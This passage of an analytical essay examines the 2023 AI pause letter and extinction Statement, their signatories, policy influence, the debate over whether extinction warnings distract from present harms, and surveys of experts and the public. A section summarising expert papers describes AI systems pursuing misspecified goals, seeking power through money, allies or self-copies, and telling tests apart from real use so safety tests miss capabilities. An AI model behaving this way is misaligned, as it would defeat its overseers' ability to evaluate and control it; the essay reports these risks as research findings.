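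The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also implied that governments should deal with the danger, since they already have treaties on nuclear weapons and agencies for epidemics. The comparison was not evidence that the dangers are alike. People have seen what nuclear bombs and epidemics do, whereas the warning of extinction by AI rested on arguments about machines that did not exist.

In an email that Bova reported in *Entrepreneur*, Hendrycks gave the mechanisms that the 22-word statement left out: AI-made biological weapons deadlier than natural epidemics, global misinformation, and a dependence on AI that would make it hard to shut the machines down. The first two mainly involve misuse, and the third concerns control. Misinformation is also a strange risk to cite in support of a statement about extinction. Readers who saw only the statement could not tell which of these risks the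 signatories had in mind, and different signatories probably had different ones in mind.

The wording began to shift on the first day. The signatories had asked for a priority "alongside" nuclear war, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that was not in the statement they signed. Headlines also differed on who had issued the warning. The center's attributed it to "Top AI Scientists", the German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* to executives, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* to an industry. Each description fits some of the signatories, but a reader who pictures executives is more likely to suspect a commercial motive than one who pictures professors.

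The center also said in its preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Common knowledge exists when everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else does. A researcher who fears ridicule may keep quiet even if most of her colleagues privately agree with her, and a public list shows her that they do. Tegmark described a similar purpose for the pause letter. He told Albergotti that people had been afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", that his main goal had been to make them feel safe discussing a slowdown, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said this six months after the letter, when there had been no pause. In March his institute's staff had called a pause by the companies their "central hope". They could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but Tegmark's account of his main goal is weaker evidence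 because he gave it after the fact, when it is easier to describe a goal that has been met.

### Why people signed

The number of people who signed the pause letter is uncertain. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 1,000 signatures in March. The institute's page lists 31,810, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gives more than 30,000, while a student paper from the spring of 2023 puts the total above 50,000. The largest figure may include unchecked names. After someone leaked the text on social media, pranksters added false signatures before the official release. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature on the Statement's shorter list by email or personal contact.

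That student paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), is also the best evidence of what the signatories meant by signing. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories, mainly the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly everyone on the early list with a connection to MIT. They received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people, from retired academics to chief executives.

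Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole letter. The institute's staff had written the text before approaching most signatories, who could sign or decline but not change it. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that he had weighed it up and agreed on average.

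The researchers wanted attention from different audiences. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of brain science, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators and expected little from the signatures themselves. Others wanted the public to notice.

Struckman and Kupiec found that a large majority of their interviewees did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Most mentioned lost jobs. Interviewees also worried about convincing fraud, political manipulation, people becoming attached to chatbots, and companies more powerful than most states. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said, and he wanted to deal with the dangers already present. The software researcher James Koppel disagreed, because he thought even a 1% chance of wiping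 out humanity was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

Andrew Barto, a founder of the method of training machines by reward, had several of these worries. He feared propaganda and compared releasing untested AI to letting the public test a new kind of bridge. He also raised Wiener's problem of machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want. Barto later signed the Statement too, so people who signed its sentence about extinction may have broader concerns.

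The study was coursework without peer review. About a quarter of the people approached took part, and those who felt uneasy about having signed may have been more eager to explain themselves. None of the rating questions covered extinction, so the "large majority" is an impression from conversations and written answers. Still, a few people like Vardi are enough to show that signing the pause letter did not reliably indicate fear of an existential catastrophe.

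A signature count shows how many people preferred publicly supporting a text to staying silent. It can overstate or understate how many shared a particular fear, since Vardi signed the pause letter without sharing its main fear, while Hinton was alarmed and did not sign. Neither organization reported how many people it had asked or how many had refused, so the share who agreed to sign is unknown. Signatures on the Statement are easier to interpret because it makes only one claim, but that claim is about priorities, so Koppel's reasoning would justify signing at a probability of 1%, and somebody else might sign at 50%.

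The signatories' names were more informative than their number. Before 2023, a politician might reasonably have believed that no leading AI scientist took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures were enough to refute that.

### From the letters to Bletchley

The organizers of both texts quickly claimed influence on governments, and some of their claims rest only on timing. The Future of Life Institute's staff noted that in the week of the pause letter, an American advocacy group had asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint was hardly an independent reaction. The staff also said that the United Nations agency UNESCO had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. UNESCO had adopted its AI ethics principles in 2021 and used the letter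 as an occasion to promote them.

The Center for AI Safety made a similar argument about the White House in its newsletter. President Biden's press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, and now the administration's research plan called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The language did change, but the White House published the plan on May 23, a week before the Statement. The pause letter or Hinton's warnings might have influenced the plan's final wording, but so might the release of ChatGPT.

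In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the Statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, and the official account of that meeting mentioned "existential threats", so the Statement cannot have introduced him to the idea. It may have made the idea easier to act on, and in early June he announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety.

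Tegmark told Albergotti that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate". Altman testified at one in May, but senators would have had good reason to question the head of OpenAI even without the letter, because ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. The July hearing is better evidence of the researchers' influence, since the senators invited Bengio and Russell to explain their fears.

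Some politicians cited the warnings. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the European Union's AI law responded with their own open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit. In September, von der Leyen read out the Statement in her annual address to the Parliament. Sunak quoted it in a speech on October 26, a week before his summit. He added that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialize.

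These leaders might have acted the same way without the warnings, and the European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021. The warnings most clearly affected the leaders' vocabulary. ChatGPT alone could have put AI on every government's agenda, but leaders would probably not have discussed extinction in major speeches if researchers had not done so first.

The United States responded on October 30, when Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs to the government and called for guidance on watermarking. Both measures resemble items in the pause letter, but the order does not mention the letter, and policy researchers had been discussing such ideas for some time. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain.

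Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration contained neither the word "extinction" nor a call for a pause, and companies went on training larger models. Two people who had signed the pause letter nevertheless gained official roles. Sunak had already put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a government group on AI safety, and at the summit the British government announced that Bengio would lead an international report on the science of AI risk.

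## The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many researchers who criticized the 2023 warnings agreed that AI was dangerous but thought the warnings were about the wrong dangers. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a similar complaint in 2016, and after the pause letter it became one of the most common objections. Researchers now use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about the harms AI causes now.

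### The critics' case

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a reply to the pause letter on March 31. Gebru wrote it with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They named three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media were reproducing prejudice and polluting the supply of information, and a few people were gaining too much power.

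Gebru and her co-authors also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine seem to blame, when responsibility lies with the people who build and deploy it. In Entman's terms, they disputed the warnings' account of the cause and the remedy as well as the problem. Someone who fears a rogue machine will want research on controlling machines, but Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

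Gebru and her co-authors overstated one point when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, among which they listed synthetic media. The letter's drafters had raised concerns about machine-made propaganda and asked for watermarks on synthetic content, a proposal that Gebru's group supported.

Mitchell's criticism became more personal when Hinton left Google. She had helped lead the company's AI ethics team until Google forced her out, soon after Gebru's departure in 2020. TRT World quoted her complaint that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She had earlier told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast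 Company that Hinton had not "really show[n] up" when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks inside Google. The critics resented the attention Hinton received because they had warned about harms they could document and lost their jobs, though none of this bears on whether he was right about future machines.

Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, gave a longer list of present harms in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The list included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In the summer of 2023, for example, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary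 promises about the most significant risks. Hanna and Bender called these promises toothless. In their view, companies can get credit for worrying about future machines while the rules for their present products stay weak.

Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That claim has become harder to defend as the systems have improved. But the rest of their case doesn't depend on it, because a wrongful arrest is just as harmful whether or not a later system could escape human control.

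The editors of *Nature* adopted the objection in June 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints their two main reasons. The first was that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens arguments for regulating them. The second was that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told *Nature* that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

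Critics were still making the argument in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. Executives have also raised the objection. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, said in a May 2023 news story carried by TRT World that talk of extinction was "harmful to those real pragmatic policy efforts". A company might gain from stressing a distant danger, which draws attention away from its current products, or from dismissing it, which makes strict rules for its next model less likely. The motives on either side are therefore a poor guide to who is right.

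Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* said that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers. The distraction hypothesis is a separate claim about each group: the public might worry less about present harms, policymakers might spend their time on hypothetical ones, and money and research effort might move from present harms to hypothetical ones. Evidence about one group does not settle the question for the others, since voters could care about discrimination as much as ever while their government holds a summit on extinction.

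### Price's low bar

Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, then developed the answer into a general argument about risk in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100.

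Price argues that the bar should be far lower when everyone's life is at stake. He takes the rate of serious airline accidents, which he puts at about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so with eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million.

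Price infers that someone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. Similarly, an emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not have had such evidence when leading scientists such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them. Yet they had called the concern "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand.

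An obvious objection to the rule is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many experts' estimates, but they are judgments about machines nobody has built, and other experts reject them. How much the rule requires in practice depends on whose probabilities one accepts.

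Price's argument succeeds against the editorial's dismissive language. It is less useful for setting priorities, because a reason to take a risk seriously does not determine how much to spend on it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1%, and a research program would reduce it by a thousandth of its size. Counting only people now alive, the program would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If the program has only a one in a hundred chance of working, the figure falls to 800, and a program that corrects biased medical software and reliably saves 2,000 people would be a better use of the money. These numbers are invented, but they show that a critic can accept Price's rule and still put present harms first. The central question is whether anyone can do useful work on the distant risk, which Andrew Ng doubted in 2015.

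The harm a false alarm would do matters too. An emergency room can be cautious because an unnecessary examination does little harm. A mistaken warning also does little harm if it leads only to more safety research, but if it leads to a long halt in AI development, the harm could include delayed medicines. The standard a warning has to meet should therefore depend on what the person giving it asks for.

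Price's rule also supports one of *Nature*'s worries. The editors had said that a military race to build AI raised the risk of catastrophic war. By Price's reasoning, if warnings about all-powerful machines make such a war even slightly more likely, that possibility deserves serious attention, though Price does not discuss it.

His other answer is that people should care about both kinds of risk. Decisions about AI today can limit the choices available later, so he thinks regulators should consider present and future dangers together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both, and Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that the short-term and long-term dangers were both "very serious". The critics could agree and still say that in practice attention to one kind of risk crowds out attention to the other.

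### The argument in steps

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. They found few academic papers that set out the objection rigorously, so they reconstructed it from journalism and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

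Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than extinction warnings. They also found no reason why investment must reduce work on present harms. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have long been prominent in many fields, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the risks of their products.

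Swoboda and colleagues offer only thin evidence about how companies frame the subject. They mention that Google's chief executive called the company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and suspended it. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. The first case shows that Google took a present harm seriously once it became embarrassing. The second shows that OpenAI may have wanted silence about risk in general, but neither case shows how companies usually talk about AI.

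Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction hypothesis is "largely unsupported", though they concede there may be some distraction. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence they had, but they set the critics a demanding test. Critics need only claim that warnings made the existing problem somewhat worse, not that they caused the investment boom or the power of executives. The reconstruction also largely leaves out Gebru's point about blame. People could be as worried about deepfakes as before but less inclined to hold the companies responsible. One of the paper's lead authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

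### Experiments on the public

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one experiment.

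Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

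The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading none. A positive number means readers gave higher ratings. The P value in brackets is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values upward because they tested 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, about three or four tests would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the 69 effects existed.

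| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
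| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 1 they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, the opposite of what the objection predicts, although Study 3 gave only weak support for this. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include extinction.

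One result in Study 2 supports the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value missed the usual threshold by 0.001, which is too little to justify dismissing the result. Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one, and found a small rise in the ratings. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 gives a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely under Study 3's conditions. But Study 3 had no British participants, and a smaller distraction effect remains possible.

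The experiments' limits matter more than this one number. Participants read unsigned headlines, so the results do not show how people respond when Hinton or Bengio gives the warning. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions immediately after a single reading, whereas critics worry about months of repeated warnings. The existential headlines displaced no other news in the experiment, because the control group read no headlines. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests. Rating scales have a similar weakness because participants can give every risk a ten without choosing among them, as a legislature must.

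Hoes's own wording was more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias, but they did not measure how policymakers use their time or where research money goes.

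### What Americans thought of the Statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, began polling Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction three days after it was published. The poll surveyed 2,407 adults on June 2 and 3, 2023, and was weighted to resemble the national population. It found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Asked whether they supported it, 58% said they did and 22% said they opposed it. Agreeing committed respondents to nothing, and Rethink Priorities cautioned that their agreement might not carry over to particular policies.

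An estimated 68% of respondents worried about AI's effects on their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Rethink Priorities had asked the same question in mid-April, before Hinton's resignation and the Statement, and the answers had barely changed. A randomly chosen respondent from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no difference. The warnings of May 2023 therefore had little immediate effect on everyday worry. They may still have affected views about the long-term future, which the question did not cover. The comparison also leaves out any effect of the pause letter, which appeared before the April survey.

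The survey also shows how much answers about extinction depend on how the question is asked. In the earlier survey, which offered a scale of verbal options, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when respondents had to give a percentage chance that it would happen by 2100, the average was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would have answered zero. A journalist could use these figures to report either that the public is terrified or that it is unconcerned.

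For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to give reasons for their view of the statement, then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed. An answer could fall into more than one category. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other things mattered more. Another 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. One of them recalled writing a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and added "here we are 39 years later". Smaller groups said that people would stay in control (8.8%) or that AI was not capable of such harm (5%).

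The people who put other priorities first mostly named climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not the harms of existing AI, so their argument differed from Gebru's and Bender's. The Statement's wording probably encouraged this, because many respondents rejected its comparison of AI with such threats. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). The sample was small and unweighted, and people don't always know the real reasons for their opinions. Still, the responses suggest that for ordinary Americans, the risk of extinction from AI competed for attention more with other problems than with AI's present harms.

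### News coverage after ChatGPT

Much of what the public knows about AI risk comes from the news, where extinction warnings could crowd out other stories. Ryazanov and colleagues provide some evidence on this with articles they collected from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They describe coverage as growing tenfold, but their monthly averages rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. With that much growth, the number of stories about present harms would have more than tripled even if their share of coverage had halved.

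The share of articles with language about risk, crime, deception or weapons rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and "warning" and related words tripled in frequency relative to the rest of the text. Two readers classified 400 sentences that contained such language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it.

Most of that increase came from specific abuses, such as sophisticated email fraud and cheating in exams. ChatGPT and its rivals are a more likely cause of these stories than any open letter, because they made such abuses easy. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats also added to the increase, as their share roughly doubled. The researchers' warnings may have contributed to that, but the study cannot separate their influence from that of the general excitement about chatbots. Present harms did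 not disappear from the news when the researchers issued their warnings.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, and news outlets in six countries. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25% to 45% of the articles, depending on the country, and deliberate misuse in 31% to 39%. The category that includes dangerous and uncontrolled AI was highest in Israel, at 21.4%, and was 20% in the United States. That category also covers ordinary failures such as unreliable chatbots, so the share of articles about extinction must be lower.

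These figures contradict the idea that stories about extinction dominated the news, at least on the free websites that Allaham and colleagues could collect. The figures do not show whether present harms would have received more coverage without the warnings. The researchers counted articles without measuring their prominence, and they did not track how the mix of coverage changed after the spring of 2023.

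They also found that, when covering AI safety, right-leaning American outlets wrote more about mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. On discrimination, left-leaning outlets reported cases such as the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition system mistook her for a carjacker. Right-leaning outlets complained that AI systems were biased against conservatives. People who follow only one kind of outlet may therefore get a much more lopsided picture of the risks than the averages suggest.

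### Policy attention and money

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is the best evidence that policy attention has shifted toward catastrophic risk. World leaders rarely meet about AI, so making catastrophic risk the main subject of their first summit left less room to discuss discrimination or labor. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally deals with global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. That comparison is only partly convincing, because deepfakes and the exploitation of data workers also cross borders.

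American policy in the same period fits the hypothesis less well. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as the training of very large models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly, he said, because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialized models. So concern about other risks helped defeat a bill on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the critics feared.

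These examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but not how much time they gave each. A proper test would count bills, hearings and regulators' staff for each kind of risk before and after the spring of 2023, and compare the change with earlier trends. Swoboda and colleagues offer only examples, and the critics' evidence on this point is no better, since Hanna and Bender also rely on a few events, such as the executives' meeting with Biden.

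Distraction is most plausible in theory when it comes to funding, because money spent on one cause can't be spent on another. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that Google searches for the subject held steady or grew. This is evidence against a collapse, but a smaller diversion of money could have gone unnoticed. If spending on AI's present harms rose from $8 million to $10 million while spending on existential risk rose from $2 million to $20 million, the first field's share would drop from 80% to a third even though it had more money than before. Whether it had lost anything would depend on what the new donors would otherwise have funded. Someone who gives only because of fears about extinction may never have considered funding a project on biased hiring software.

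The conflict can be sharper within a single project. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from a model's training text. A researcher concerned about discrimination may see this as a priority, while one concerned about loss of control may think it does nothing to prevent a powerful system from pursuing the wrong goal. If they work on the same model and share a budget, one of them will have to give way.

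## Expert disagreement between 2023 and early 2026

The one-sentence Statement of May 2023 gave no reasons for fearing extinction, and critics thought it drew attention away from present harms. Several of the Statement's signatories responded to both problems in a longer paper. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) explained step by step how people might lose control of AI, and said that the choice between present and emerging risks was "not a question of either/or". The first version came out in October 2023, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Stuart Russell; David Krueger, who had suggested the Statement's single sentence; and Daniel Kahneman, whose disease experiment Entman used to explain framing.

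### From a sentence to an assessment

The *Science* paper starts with training. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward usually captures only part of what they want, so the system may learn to pursue the literal target. Training also never covers every situation, and a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in an unfamiliar one. The paper then follows Hinton's and Bengio's earlier warnings about systems that seek power as a means to a goal, and adds examples such as gaining money, human allies or extra copies of themselves. People might also give up control voluntarily, because if machines work faster and more cheaply than people, a company that pays staff to check every decision may lose to one that doesn't.

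Most of the paper's figures concern speed and support the timing premise. Each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Bengio and colleagues supported the control premise by pointing to computer worms, which have long spread and avoided detection, and to how quickly programmers had connected GPT-4 to web browsers and chemistry tools. These examples are reasons to think that a system with bad goals would be hard to contain, but they are not evidence that a system would acquire such goals. The paper supports that claim mostly by argument.

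Bengio and his co-authors also acknowledged that they did not know how long the missing capabilities would take to develop, or whether technical work could solve the problem of controlling AI in time. They asked readers only to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. They gave no probability of extinction and conceded that researchers lacked a consensus on how extreme risks would arise.

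"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" made much more specific requests than the Statement on AI Risk. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. It also proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This was a sensible answer to disagreement about timing, because a skeptic who expects slow progress should also expect such rules to impose little burden. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that capable systems would be dangerous at all.

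In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental work, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people from outside AI, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 Statement, did not. The institute listed extinction as the last of several concerns, after economic obsolescence and loss of freedom, and gave no probability or mechanism. It called for far more than the 2023 Statement had, but offered hardly any more evidence. It also didn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, which matters because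 AI researchers have disagreed about whether such development would be safe since surveys of them began.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of work the British government assigned to Bengio at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisers. Bengio's panel concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The panel also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so safety tests might miss dangerous capabilities. It reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control, and it made no policy recommendations.

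Bengio's name is on all four documents, but they make very different claims. He signed two short texts that mention extinction without giving evidence, helped write a paper that sets out a mechanism, and led an assessment whose panel found that existing AI systems could not yet do what he fears. Citing the assessment as official confirmation of the 2023 Statement therefore overstates its findings. However, the panel treated loss of control as a subject for governments to monitor, which few official bodies had done before 2023.

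### The AI Impacts surveys

A list of signatures identifies some worried researchers but doesn't show what others think. AI Impacts, a research organization, has surveyed the field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' third survey, conducted in October 2023. The organization contacted researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each $50 or a donation to charity. Of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

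Each participant answered one of three questions about extinction. The first was what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years". The table compares the answers with those from 2022, when AI Impacts asked only the first two.

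| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean (answers) | 2023 median | 2023 mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% (149) | 5% | 16.2% (1,321) |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% (162) | 10% | 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% (655) |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of participants gave very high figures. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so its probability cannot be higher than the first row's. Yet the median in the second row was twice as high. Grace and her co-authors assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that the second group was just more pessimistic. The mention of control probably brought a vivid scenario to mind. If naming a cause can double the median, a difference between 5% and 10% is too small to mean much.

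The 5% figure nevertheless became famous. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described a run of headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines presented the median as a shared belief, although half the participants answered 5% or more and the other half 5% or less. The figure also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, but the headlines mentioned only extinction. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead researcher, said that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, but in the survey 70% wanted society to give it higher priority.

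Researchers also cited the survey. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and co-authors, cited it alongside the Statement as evidence that many AI researchers think losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. This was a fair use of the survey, because the paper was discussing how bad the outcome could be and said that opinions varied on its probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the survey as a baseline, against which the Harvard audience, with its initial median of 50%, looked extremely worried.

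Citing the Statement and the survey together can make them look more independent than they are. The survey's list of participants who agreed to be named includes Bengio; Dan Hendrycks, who organized the Statement; and Benjamin Rosman, who had signed the pause letter. Jan Brauner was a senior author of both the survey and the *Science* paper. A few signatories among 2,778 participants would barely affect the results, but the group that issued the warnings overlapped with the group that measured opinion about them.

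### Dietterich's objection

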